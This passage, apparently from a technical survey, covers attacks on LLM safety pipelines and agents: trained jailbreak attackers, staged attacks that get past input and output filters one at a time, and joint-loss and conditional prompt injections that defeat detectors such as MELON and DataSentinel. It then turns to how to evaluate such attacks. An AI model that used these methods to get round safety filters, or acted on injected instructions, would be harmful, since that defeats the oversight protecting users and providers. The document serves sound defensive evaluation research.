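An attacker model trained on one target worked best on that target and remained strong on others of similar robustness. Transfer was weaker between models of very different robustness. Attackers trained on weak models failed on robust ones, probably because they never had to overcome much resistance. Attackers trained on robust models did worse on weak models than attackers trained on those weak models. The researchers think the attackers trained on robust models work around defenses the weaker models don't have. An evaluator who reuses an attacker should choose one trained on a similarly robust model, and retrain it if it fails.

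The researchers also tested IHO on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter of undisclosed design, with 128 attempts per goal. An attacker trained directly on the service succeeded on 85.0% of goals, and one trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. Inpainting reached 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 22.5%. If the test used the 40 new goals, the two IHO attackers differ by only three goals, which is weak evidence that either is better. The researchers suggest that the attacker trained on Qwen did better because Qwen complied more often early on and so provided more good examples.

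A provider is also less likely to notice a reused attacker, because it sends the service only its final attempts. Being noticed can end an attack early. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though it had given them access for this kind of testing.

### The cost of training, spread over many goals

If training takes $T$ queries and the attacker then needs $q$ queries per goal, attacking $N$ goals takes

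$$\frac{T}{N}+q$$

queries per goal. In one comparison, IHO needed 11 attempts per goal to succeed on 30% of goals, Jailbreak-R1 needed 71 and Inpainting 252. IHO thus saves 241 queries per goal compared with Inpainting, so its 92,000 training queries pay off after about 380 goals. Training pays off sooner on a target that Inpainting can hardly break at all.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* also reports that IHO uses far less computation than Jailbreak-R1 to reach the same 30%. But the calculation multiplies the computation for each Jailbreak-R1 prompt by 75, a factor that seems to be meant for Inpainting, which fills in its blanks in 75 steps. Without this factor, IHO and Jailbreak-R1 use about the same amount of computation.

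Two older attackers are also trained in advance, but in different ways. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) observed that GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss and discards many others that would have worked. A suffix with a low average loss can still fail because its loss on the first token of the answer may be high, and a model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse. Keeping every candidate raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77% on 30 goals. Liao and Sun then trained a language model to generate suffixes like the successful ones. The training data contained 200 successful suffixes per goal, according to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which presents a successor.

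AmpleGCG generates 200 suffixes for a new goal in about 4 seconds. It succeeded on 99% of 100 goals in 6 minutes, while ordinary GCG took 122 hours and succeeded on 1%. GCG had already failed on more than half of these goals, even using all its candidate suffixes. AmpleGCG's training data came from GCG runs on 445 goals, which would take about 540 hours at ordinary GCG's speed and aren't included in the 6 minutes. AmpleGCG receives no feedback from its target. In the later tests of IHO, it succeeded on at most 25% of goals against the Qwen models, at most 2% against Llama 3 8B, and none against any model with a defense.

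*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model with reinforcement learning in three stages. The model first imitates 2,000 example attacks. It then earns rewards for prompts that differ from each other but keep the original goal. This second stage requires no queries to the target. Finally, the model attacks three deliberately weakened copies of a target, from the weakest to the strongest. Without these copies, successes were too rare for the reward to rise steadily. The last stage requires a model whose weights can be changed, so it can't be run on a closed service.

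| | AmpleGCG | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Successful suffixes | Rewards | Better and worse prompts |
| Access during training | Weights of two models | Weights of one model | Answers only |
| Setup | GCG runs on 445 goals | 2,000 examples, 6,000 goals, a trained classifier, three weakened models | About 92,000 queries on 60 goals |
| Adapts to the target | No | Slightly, with extra training | Yes, with retraining |

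Guo and colleagues also gave their attacker a little extra training on particular targets. Training on Llama-2-7B raised the success rate against that model by 3.8% but lowered it against Llama-3-8B by 4.3%. They concede that safety classifiers easily detect their attacker's prompts, and the tests of IHO support this. Adding a detector to Qwen2.5-7B cut Jailbreak-R1's success rate on the training goals from 92% to 38%.

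### Could one attacker become a standard test?

The designers of IHO hope it can do for language models what *AutoAttack* did for image classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because evaluators kept overestimating defenses by choosing poor settings for their attacks. AutoAttack combines Square Attack with three attacks that use gradients, two of which are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. These two start with a large step size and halve it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving.

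Croce and Hein ran these attacks with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers. All but one were less accurate under attack than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench covered over 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, varied attacks, and automatic checks that the attacks have converged.

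IHO has some of these strengths. It used nearly the same settings for every target, and it can attack a whole pipeline without knowing what is inside. But it is a single attack, whereas AutoAttack combines several that tend to fail in different situations. A comparable test for language models could combine IHO with an evolutionary search and Best-of-N, which matched IHO on the training goals for Llama 3 8B. The results for IHO come from its designers. They also cover only jailbreaks, so they don't show how well it would find prompt injections.

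Since "harmful" has no formal definition, a standard jailbreak test would also need a standard judge. The difference between StrongREJECT and HarmBench on circuit breakers shows how much the choice of judge can affect the results.

A published attacker model would also become less useful as developers trained their models to refuse its usual prompts. AutoAttack avoids this problem by computing new adversarial images for every classifier. The training procedure is therefore a better candidate for a standard than any one attacker model. Evaluators would have to repeat the training for each defense, which takes tens of thousands of queries but is feasible for developers and for anyone testing a model with open weights.

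Even then, passing the test would not prove that a defense is robust. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses. RobustBench lists each defense's lowest known accuracy next to its AutoAttack score, and a leaderboard for language models could similarly show the result of the strongest known attack next to that of the standard attack.

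## Defenses made of several components

Developers combine several components because an attack succeeds only if the same input gets past all of them. The model may refuse a prompt that the input filter missed, and the output filter may block an answer that the model shouldn't have given. How much protection each component adds depends largely on whether an attacker can work on them one at a time.

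Suppose the toy pipeline has no rewriter, and its input filter, model and output filter independently let through 50%, 40% and 20% of an attacker's attempts. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ per attempt, or once every 25 attempts on average. If the attacker can instead test each component alone and build the trigger from three parts, one per component, finding a part that works takes an average of 2 attempts for the input filter, 2.5 for the model and 5 for the output filter, or 9.5 in total.

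The gap grows quickly as developers add layers, because the pass rates multiply when an attacker must beat every layer at once, while the attempts add up when the attacker can beat the layers separately. If ten filters each let through half of all attempts, the attacker would need an average of 1,024 attempts to beat them together but only 20 to beat them separately.

Attackers can rarely call a component directly, but learning which component blocked an attempt is just as useful. They can then submit complete triggers, keep every part that has passed, and change only the part that failed. On average, the input filter blocks 1 attempt, the model 1.5 and the output filter 4, so attackers need 7.5 attempts including the successful one. This is fewer than the 9.5 needed to attack each component separately, because an attempt that passes one component also tests the next.

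### Interference between stages

Real triggers are harder to divide into separate parts for each stage, because a change that helps at one stage can hurt at another. The table gives invented pass rates for three questions, each reworded many times and sent to the toy pipeline. Each rate covers only the attempts that reached that stage, so multiplying a question's rates gives its exact overall pass rate even though the stages are not independent.

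| Question | Input filter | Model | Output filter | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do red and blue make? | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| A vaguer question about the color of plums | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| The red and blue question, with a request for an odd spelling | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.054 |

The question about plums gets past the input filter four times as often as the plain question, but the model usually answers it with another color. An attacker who looked only at the input filter would choose this question and get the lowest overall success rate. The request for an odd spelling gets more answers past the output filter, but it makes the prompt look more suspicious.

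Dependence between stages can also favor the attacker. With pass rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the joint rate is 0.2 if every attempt that passes the strictest stage also passes the others, and 0 if no attempt passes all three. Pass rates measured separately are therefore a poor guide to the pass rate of the whole pipeline. Two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same attacks, so adding the second stops fewer attacks than multiplying their pass rates would predict.

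### A joint loss over model and detector

An attacker can account for interference by optimizing against several components at once. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did so against detectors that check what a tool returns before an agent acts on it. The attacker plants an instruction and an optimized string in an email or a review. The detector and the agent both read this text, so an attacker with the weights of both can compute a gradient from each and minimize

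$$L_{\text{joint}} = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}}$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the negative log-probability that the agent starts to call the attacker's tool, and $L_{\text{detect}}$ is the negative log-probability that the detector classifies the text as harmless. Zhan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With equal weights, minimizing the loss maximizes the product of the two probabilities, which is the joint pass rate if the components are independent.

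The joint loss can still reward unnecessary changes to the detector's output. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 lets text through whether it assigns a probability of 0.6 or 0.99 to the text being harmless, but moving from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the joint loss as much as making the tool call 1.65 times as likely. The search may therefore favor text that makes the tool call less likely, even though the higher detector score has no benefit. An attacker could prevent this by ignoring the detector's loss whenever the text already passes.

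When the detector and the agent had different tokenizers, Zhan and colleagues alternated optimization steps between the detector and the agent. For a paraphraser, they optimized two strings. The first makes the agent follow the planted instruction, and the second makes the paraphraser reproduce the instruction and the first string unchanged. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B, they used 5 tokens for the first string and 150 for the second.

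Adapted attacks succeeded in more than half the cases against each of eight defenses tested one at a time: a fine-tuned detector, a language model prompted to detect injections, a perplexity filter, a warning in the prompt, delimiters around the tool's output, repetition of the user's request, paraphrasing, and training on failed attacks. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent and covered all eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six on the Llama agent. The fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the plain injections on each agent, but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

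These success rates exceed those of plain injections on undefended agents, which were 56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. The defenses could still be useful, because the fair comparison is with an optimized attack on an undefended agent. Zhan and colleagues made this comparison on 16 cases from AgentDojo, where the optimized attack succeeded in 9 without a defense, 7 with the warning, and 5 with the prompted detector. The detector may have helped, but a difference of four cases is weak evidence. Zhan and colleagues suspect that attacks did worse on AgentDojo because its texts are almost four times as long, which makes the string harder to optimize.

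Sequences of actions create the same problem as layers. To steal data, the agent had to make two tool calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it to the attacker. The string had been optimized only for the first call. Averaged over the defenses, the Vicuna agent made the first call in 90% of cases and the second in 75% of those, so about 68% of the attempts succeeded.

Zhan and colleagues never combined defenses, but say that using all three detection methods together could catch more attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combined guardrails, but their systematic evaluation tested each defense separately.

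### Carrying a string through the model's answer

An attacker cannot compute a joint gradient through the model and the guard when the guard checks the model's answer instead of the attacker's text, because the gradient cannot pass through the answer's discrete tokens.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, avoided this problem by getting the model to copy the attack on the guard into its answer. Write $f$ for the model, $G$ for the guard (1 means blocked), and $\cdot$ for joining two texts. The attacker looks for a string $\Delta$ that makes the guard accept any answer $r$, and a prefix $q$ that makes the model begin its answer to any prompt $p$ with $\Delta$:

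$$G(\Delta \cdot r) = 0 \qquad\qquad f(q \cdot p) = \Delta \cdot f(p)$$

If both conditions held perfectly, adding $q$ to any working jailbreak would defeat the whole system. In practice, they hold only approximately. The attacker can optimize $\Delta$ on the guard alone, using gradients or random token swaps. The attacker can then build $q$ without optimization from a few example conversations whose answers begin with $\Delta$, which are enough for the model to imitate the pattern.

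On Vicuna-33B, GCG's success rate was 90% without a guard and about 15% with either of two guards. Adding the prefix raised the guarded rate to between 55% and 73%. Mangaokar and colleagues report an 80% success rate on Llama-2-70B guarded by GPT-3.5, although they had optimized against neither model. These are old models, and the pipelines had no input filter. As *STACK* points out, an input filter could easily stop this attack by blocking the suspicious prompt.

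### STACK: one component after another

*STACK*, short for "staged attack", extends this idea to pipelines with filters on both sides of the model. Its main target was the open model Qwen3-14B. A smaller open model, Gemma 2, served as both filters, using only instructions and a few examples. The final prompt combines a string that gets past the input filter, a request to repeat a second string that gets the answer past the output filter, and a persuasive rewording of the harmful request. The rewording comes from PAP, a 2024 attack that uses persuasion techniques from social science.

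The attacker sees only whether an attempt passed and, if not, which component blocked it. The search scores each candidate string by trying it on 16 requests and counting how many pass. It has to target the components in order, since a prompt blocked by the input filter gives no information about the output filter. To guard against interference between the two strings, the researchers put random tokens in the second string's place while searching for the first, then counted any block by the input filter as a failure while searching for the second.

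The test set, ClearHarm, consists of requests to which any useful answer would be dangerous. PAP alone succeeded on 99% of them without filters and 0% with filters. *STACK* reached 71%, with 40 rewordings per request. Four combinations of strings performed noticeably differently on the full pipeline, even though each string had worked well on its own component.

The added strings explain much of the gap between 71% and 99%, because they distracted the model and made its answers less helpful or off topic. When the researchers removed the filters, prompts with these strings still did worse than PAP alone and scored close to 71%, so the filters stopped few of the finished prompts. A search that included the model's answers in its objective might recover some of this loss.

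Developing the strings took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors. *STACK* puts the cost at about \$1,000, excluding the considerable cost of trying out settings. Against a live service, the number of queries would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. One search against the input filter runs for 1,024 steps, with 16 candidates per step and 16 requests per candidate. That makes about 260,000 queries, and the researchers ran 20 such searches.

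A transfer version of the attack avoids almost all of these queries. The researchers optimized the strings on a substitute pipeline, with Qwen3 as the filter and much simpler instructions, and used its scores instead of pass-or-block verdicts. This took 15 hours of computing, which cost about \$30, and the strings succeeded on 33% of requests on the real target. The attack itself sent the target only 40 prompts per request. However, to save time, the researchers used the target's individual components to test which strings transferred best. An attacker without access to those components would have to compare pairs of strings on the whole pipeline, which takes more queries, so the 33% is somewhat optimistic for such an attacker.

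The researchers also attacked two commercial systems from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, one component at a time. They used different methods from those in the main experiment and found vulnerabilities in both systems. On Claude, with its reasoning mode off, one template worked on 79 of 100 requests about biological weapons. The automated search failed at first because the input filter blocked every candidate, and it became useful only after people found a prompt that sometimes passed. *STACK* adds that sending so many harmful queries would have got the account banned if Anthropic hadn't approved the experiments. Both companies confirmed that the answers were harmful and patched some of the vulnerabilities.

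A joint loss accounts for interference but needs gradients or scores from every component, or from substitute models. A staged attack works with one bit of feedback per query, but it handles interference poorly and requires the attacker to know where each attempt failed. Evolutionary search and trained attacker models avoid these problems by treating the whole pipeline as a single target, but their early successes are rare if the joint pass rate is low.

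### MELON: running the agent twice

Some defenses add a second model call as a test for planted instructions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that an agent under an attacker's control no longer acts on its user's request. If $T$ is the user's task, $H$ the agent's earlier actions and $O$ the tool outputs that contain the injection, a hijacked agent's next action $A$ should satisfy

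$$P(A \mid T, H, O) \approx P(A \mid O)$$

At each step, MELON repeats the run with a neutral request, such as summarizing the tool outputs, in place of the user's. For example, a user might ask for today's appointments when the calendar contains a planted instruction to email a file to a stranger. If the agent sends the email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the calendar, so MELON raises an alarm. If the agent sends it only in the second run, the injection has not affected the real task and the agent can continue.

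Deleting the user's request worked badly because the model then generated plausible tool calls of its own. The neutral request avoids this because it normally requires no tools. MELON also stores the tool calls from all earlier neutral runs, because the normal run may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's. It compares only the tool calls, using embedding similarity, because the accompanying text can differ even when both runs carry out the same injection.

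Zhu and colleagues combined MELON with a defense that changes the prompt and reported an attack success rate of 0.32% on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an evolutionary search, which succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON's design and 95% of the time with it. These rates are far higher, but they are not directly comparable with the 0.32% because they were measured on Llama 3.3 70B.

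The defense relies on a hijacked action not depending on the user's request. An attacker can make it depend on the request because the two runs have different requests and the model can distinguish them. With the description, the search soon found instructions that apply during the real task but not during a summary. Without it, the search found triggers that happened to work only in the real run.

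A successful trigger has to cause the tool call in the normal run but not in the neutral one. If the two runs are independent, an ordinary injection that causes the call in 90% of normal runs and 90% of neutral runs gets past MELON 9% of the time, while a trigger with rates of 90% and 20% gets past 72% of the time. The search could find such triggers from its results alone, so keeping the neutral request secret gave little protection. Varying that request might make conditional instructions harder to write, but every neutral request still has to differ from the user's. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls for every user, attacked or not.

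### Data Sentinel: a hidden key

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the text contains an injection, the detector is expected to follow the injected instruction and fail to repeat the key. The defense therefore needs a detector that injections can easily distract.

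Liu and colleagues train the detector by alternating between two opposing steps. The first uses gradients to find injections that achieve the attacker's goal but leave the detector able to repeat the key. The second adjusts the detector's weights so that these injections stop it from repeating the key, while it still repeats the key when the text is clean. They report that the trained detector catches both existing and adaptive attacks.

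Nasr and colleagues tested the defense with a trained attacker model on two tasks, deciding whether a text is spam and whether its tone is positive or negative. The user asked for one task, and the attack was meant to make the model do the other. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

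This defense relied on the assumption that any text able to divert the main model would also stop the detector from repeating its key. The successful triggers redefined the main model's task, so that the user's question seemed to mean the attacker's, instead of telling the model to abandon the task. This redefinition had no bearing on the request to repeat the key, so the detector repeated it and classified the text as safe, without the attacker having to learn the key.

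The gradient search in Data Sentinel's training probably produced few plausible redefinitions of a task, so the detector was trained on few of them. A harmless note that explains how to classify a text may also look much like an injected one, so a detector that reliably catches injected notes could reject legitimate text too.

### Hiding which component acted

A system can reveal which component blocked a request without stating it. A filter may return a fixed sentence, while the model words each refusal differently. An input filter also responds sooner than an output filter, which has to wait for the model's answer. Claude Opus 4's interface stated which component had acted, while *STACK* could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

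They recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal whenever a filter blocks something. This takes an extra model call for each blocked request. It also makes mistakes harder to report, because honest users can't tell whether a filter misclassified their question or the model declined to answer it.

They suggest equalizing timing by running every request through all the stages, even after an early stage has blocked it. The provider then generates answers that nobody will see. This adds little computation if filters block one request in 2,000, but much more if an attacker sends hundreds of thousands of prompts. It also conflicts with designs that save computation by running a compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges, as Anthropic's newer system does. Such a system would have to give up some of the saving or delay responses to the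 other exchanges.

Streaming creates a further conflict between hiding the output filter and answering quickly. Many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a reply that stops halfway reveals that the filter acted. The provider can hide this by holding back each answer until the filter has checked all of it, but then every user waits longer. However, a filter that checks the answer as it appears would have stopped the transfer version of *STACK*. That version placed its string at the end of the answer, so such a filter would reach the harmful content first, and the researchers couldn't get a string at the beginning to transfer.

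In the example with pass rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, hiding the blocking stage raises the average number of attempts from 7.5 to 25, but it doesn't help against strings that an attacker has already optimized elsewhere. Against these, *STACK* recommends guard models that differ from any the public can download or query, trained on private data or built on an unreleased base model. Developers then have to pay for their own training, and they can't offer the same guard as an open model or a moderation service. Outside researchers also lose a way to find its flaws. An attacker who can query the pipeline may still train a substitute on its decisions.

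### Partial protection

The layers stopped many attacks that nobody had adapted to them. The table gives the attack success rates that *STACK* reports on ClearHarm, with each guard model filtering both the prompts sent to Qwen3-14B and its answers. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and hides it in another task, such as completing code.

| Guard model | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
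| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with examples | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of guard. WildGuard stopped almost all of Best-of-N's attempts and none of ReNeLLM's. Gemma 2, given only instructions and examples, did better than ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from the same base model to serve as a guard.

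Each pipeline gave this protection with thresholds set to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a setting the researchers call impractical for most uses and very favorable to the defender. With thresholds that ordinary users would accept, the filters would let more attacks through.

Even so, the layers also protected the system indirectly, because the staged attack had to use prompts that worked less well on the model itself.

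## Telling a failed attack from a robust defense

A successful attack shows that a defense has a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack was too weak to find the weakness. Researchers who tested image classifiers often mistook the failure of a weak attack for evidence of a strong defense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the most common errors in a checklist. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses don't.

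A good test begins with a guess about why the defense might fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* looked for such reasons in the papers and source code of thirteen image defenses. In most cases, it then used a new loss function that gradient descent could minimize, and revised that function after each failed attempt. A tester who reads the toy pipeline's code would learn that its output filter misses some odd spellings of "purple", and would aim for those. If the resulting attack still fails, the tester has to find out whether the attack itself is working properly.

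### Checks on the attack

The simplest check is to attack the model without its defense. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence that the defense works. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. Someone who used only this attack would have concluded that the Spotlighting defense worked perfectly, although the team's search got past it in nearly half the scenarios.

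The undefended rate is also the baseline for measuring how much a defense helps. Against MELON, a defense that runs the agent twice, the search succeeded in 71% of the 80 scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, only about three scenarios fewer than with no defense. If the defense consists of extra training, the baseline is the same model before that training.

A tester can also switch off components one at a time and run the attack again on each version of the pipeline. Suppose the results for the toy pipeline look like this (the numbers are invented):

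| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | 2% |
| Without the input filter | 3% |
| Without the output filter | 2% |
| Without the rewriter | 58% |
| Model alone | 90% |

The rewriter is the main obstacle, but the table doesn't show why. Its paraphrases may remove whatever makes the triggers work, or they may vary so much that the search can't reliably separate good triggers from bad ones. To find out, the tester can fix the rewriter's random choices, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for randomized defenses. If the attack then succeeds, noise was hampering the search, and the attack needs to sample more paraphrases of each candidate trigger. If it still fails, the tester should try a different type of trigger, such as one that relies on meaning.

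Removing one component at a time can miss overlaps. If two filters block the same triggers, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both might let every trigger through. The tester should also test the model with each component on its own.

Carlini and colleagues check whether an attack has had enough time by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the success rate rises. On text, a success rate that stays flat may only mean that one run got stuck. Results varied a lot between runs of the search by Nasr and colleagues, so the tester should add runs as well as queries. If the success rate has been zero since the beginning, the attack may not have received any useful feedback yet, as in the early training against Data Sentinel.

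Image researchers also check a failed attack by enlarging the permitted change to the picture until the classifier does no better than guessing. If it never gets that bad, the attack probably has a bug. Text has no comparable measure of size, but a tester can give the attacker more power instead, such as a longer trigger, access to the filter's confidence score, or control over the opening words of the answer. If the attack still fails with all these advantages, there is reason to suspect a bug in it.

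The attacks should also differ from one another, since running several near-copies of one method adds little. R2D2, for example, looked robust against random search with one handwritten template but not with another. A varied set might include an optimized suffix, a search over readable prose, random edits, a trained attacker model and a person. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results example by example, so that a goal $g$ counts as broken if any attack $a$ achieves it:

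$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{a\in A}\; s(a,g)$$

Here $s(a,g)$ is 1 if attack $a$ achieves goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. If three attacks achieve 40%, 30% and 20% of the goals, the share achieved by at least one of them is between 40% and 90%, depending on how much they overlap. Reporting only the best attack's 40% could omit more than half of the achieved goals.

On images, attacks that use gradients should nearly always beat attacks that don't, and Carlini and colleagues treat the reverse as strong evidence of gradient masking. This check doesn't carry over to text, where gradients predict the effect of a word swap so poorly that a search without them may win even when nothing blocks the gradient. Comparing an attack with a simpler one that should be weaker is more informative. For example, plain GRPO did worse against Meta-SecAlign-8B than PAIR, which involves no training.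 This suggested a problem with the GRPO attack rather than a strong defense.

### Planting a weakness

All these checks are indirect, because the tester doesn't know whether the defense has a weakness to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this problem for images by adding one. Their test modifies the defended classifier separately for each picture:

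1. Create slightly altered copies of the picture, some well within the permitted distance and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this picture.
3. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so the attack should find one.
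4. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how hard the test is.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. If an attack fails the test, the evaluation that used it is no evidence that the defense is strong, though the failure doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

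A tester could plant a weakness in the toy pipeline by training the model to say the forbidden word in certain situations. A weakness that an attacker can approach gradually is better than a random password, because failed attempts at a password reveal nothing about it and no attack can do better than guessing. For example, the model could become slightly more likely to say the word with every flower that the prompt mentions. Suppose one random prompt in 1,000 mentions enough flowers to succeed. Random guessing then has a 39% chance of finding such a prompt in 500 queries, and an attack that does no better with the same budget is not using its feedback.

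Defenses with a detector need two tests, because an attack might pass the first one while ignoring the detector. In the regular test, the detector accepts the planted examples. In the inverted test, the tester reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an example that the detector would normally flag. An attack that passes only one test is probably ignoring the detector. In prompt injection, for example, a plain instruction to send an email might easily pass the inverted test, because most detectors flag it, but fail the regular one.

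An attack that finds a planted weakness may still miss the real ones. A search over readable prose would soon find a planted weakness that ordinary words trigger, but might never produce the gibberish suffix that breaks a particular model. Planting several different kinds of weakness reduces this risk.

### Successes that aren't real

A high success rate can be wrong too, because automated attacks maximize a score and sometimes raise it without achieving the goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker model against StruQ, the defense that teaches a model to separate instructions from data. The score measured how likely the target model was to produce a certain string, and the attacker could choose both the string and the text around it. The attacker soon learned to repeat one string many times, which produced a high score because language models tend to continue a repetition.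 That score was not evidence about StruQ. The researchers recommend scores that closely match real success.

Judges can inflate success rates in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) tested five attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Only 1,437 answers, or 22%, met that standard. Even this standard was generous to the attacks, since an attempt to comply counted even if its instructions wouldn't work in practice.

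The researchers then gave four other judges a selection of these answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

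The comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the study, and the selection was balanced between correct and incorrect flags, so an identical judge would have been right exactly half the time. That judge might still recognize ordinary refusals easily. But only flagged answers count toward a reported success rate, so errors on them matter most.

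Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for false successes and the lowest afterward. This doesn't invalidate the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer.

The 213% overstatement in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* is the worst case in the study and comes from a single combination, the Inpainting attack on a model with circuit breakers. StrongREJECT scored the attack as successful on 22 of 60 goals (36.7%). A human annotator, who didn't know which attack or model had produced the answers, read all 65 flagged answers and accepted successes on only 7 goals (11.7%). The figure therefore depends on one person's reading of a few dozen answers, but the study had already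 tried to limit false successes by counting only scores above 0.8.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people can't read every flagged answer, they can label a sample and estimate the judge's *precision* $p$, which is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If the judge flagged $K_g$ answers for goal $g$, the corrected success rate over $B$ goals is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{g=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-p)^{K_g}\Big]$$

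The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the flagged answers is a real success. It is $1-0.4^3 = 0.936$ for three flagged answers at a precision of 0.6, and $1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ for five at a precision of 0.1. With a single flagged answer, these probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.1, so Schwinn and colleagues advise evaluators to collect several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

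The formula assumes that every flagged answer is equally likely to be real and that the judge's errors are independent. But errors probably cluster. For example, if a model responds to a dangerous request with a story that leaves out the dangerous details, the judge may flag every version of the story. In the extreme case, where all flagged answers for a goal are right or wrong together, the two estimates fall from 0.936 to 0.6 and from 0.41 to 0.1.

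Precision can also differ between goals. Suppose it is 1 for half the goals and 0.2 for the other half, which averages 0.6. With three flagged answers per goal, the real success rate is 74%, but the formula gives 94%. Estimating precision from a sample has a smaller, opposite effect, making the corrected rate slightly too low on average. The corrected rate is therefore an estimate, not an upper or lower limit.

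The judge's precision has to be measured on the same attack and target. Over hundreds of attempts, a judge will probably flag a few answers even from a model that never gives a harmful one. The judge's precision on this model is 0, so the corrected rate is 0. Using the precision measured on a weaker model would wrongly count many of the flagged answers as successes.

The correction also doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed, which make a defense look stronger than it is. To estimate how many there are, people have to label some of the unflagged answers. If they find nothing harmful in a random sample of 300, the true share is probably below 1%, but 10,000 unflagged answers could still include up to 100 harmful ones.

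### What people found and the search missed

The competition held by Nasr and colleagues gives another measure of how much an automated attack misses. More than 500 people competed for prizes totaling \$20,000. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

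Human attackers broke all 29 systems, so every system had a weakness. The search therefore failed in nine scenarios because it was too weak. An evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly counted those nine failures as evidence of robustness. The competition tested the search much as planted weaknesses would, but with weaknesses the systems already had.

The comparison does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. If each participant had only a 1% chance in a scenario, at least one of 300 independent participants would still succeed 95% of the time. The search ran only once per scenario. If every run had an independent 69% chance, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time, although the real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more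 than the search, and the search beat the other two.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 29% without a defense and 44% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. Skilled and unskilled participants may have divided their efforts differently between the two challenges, and some people may have submitted many hopeless attempts.

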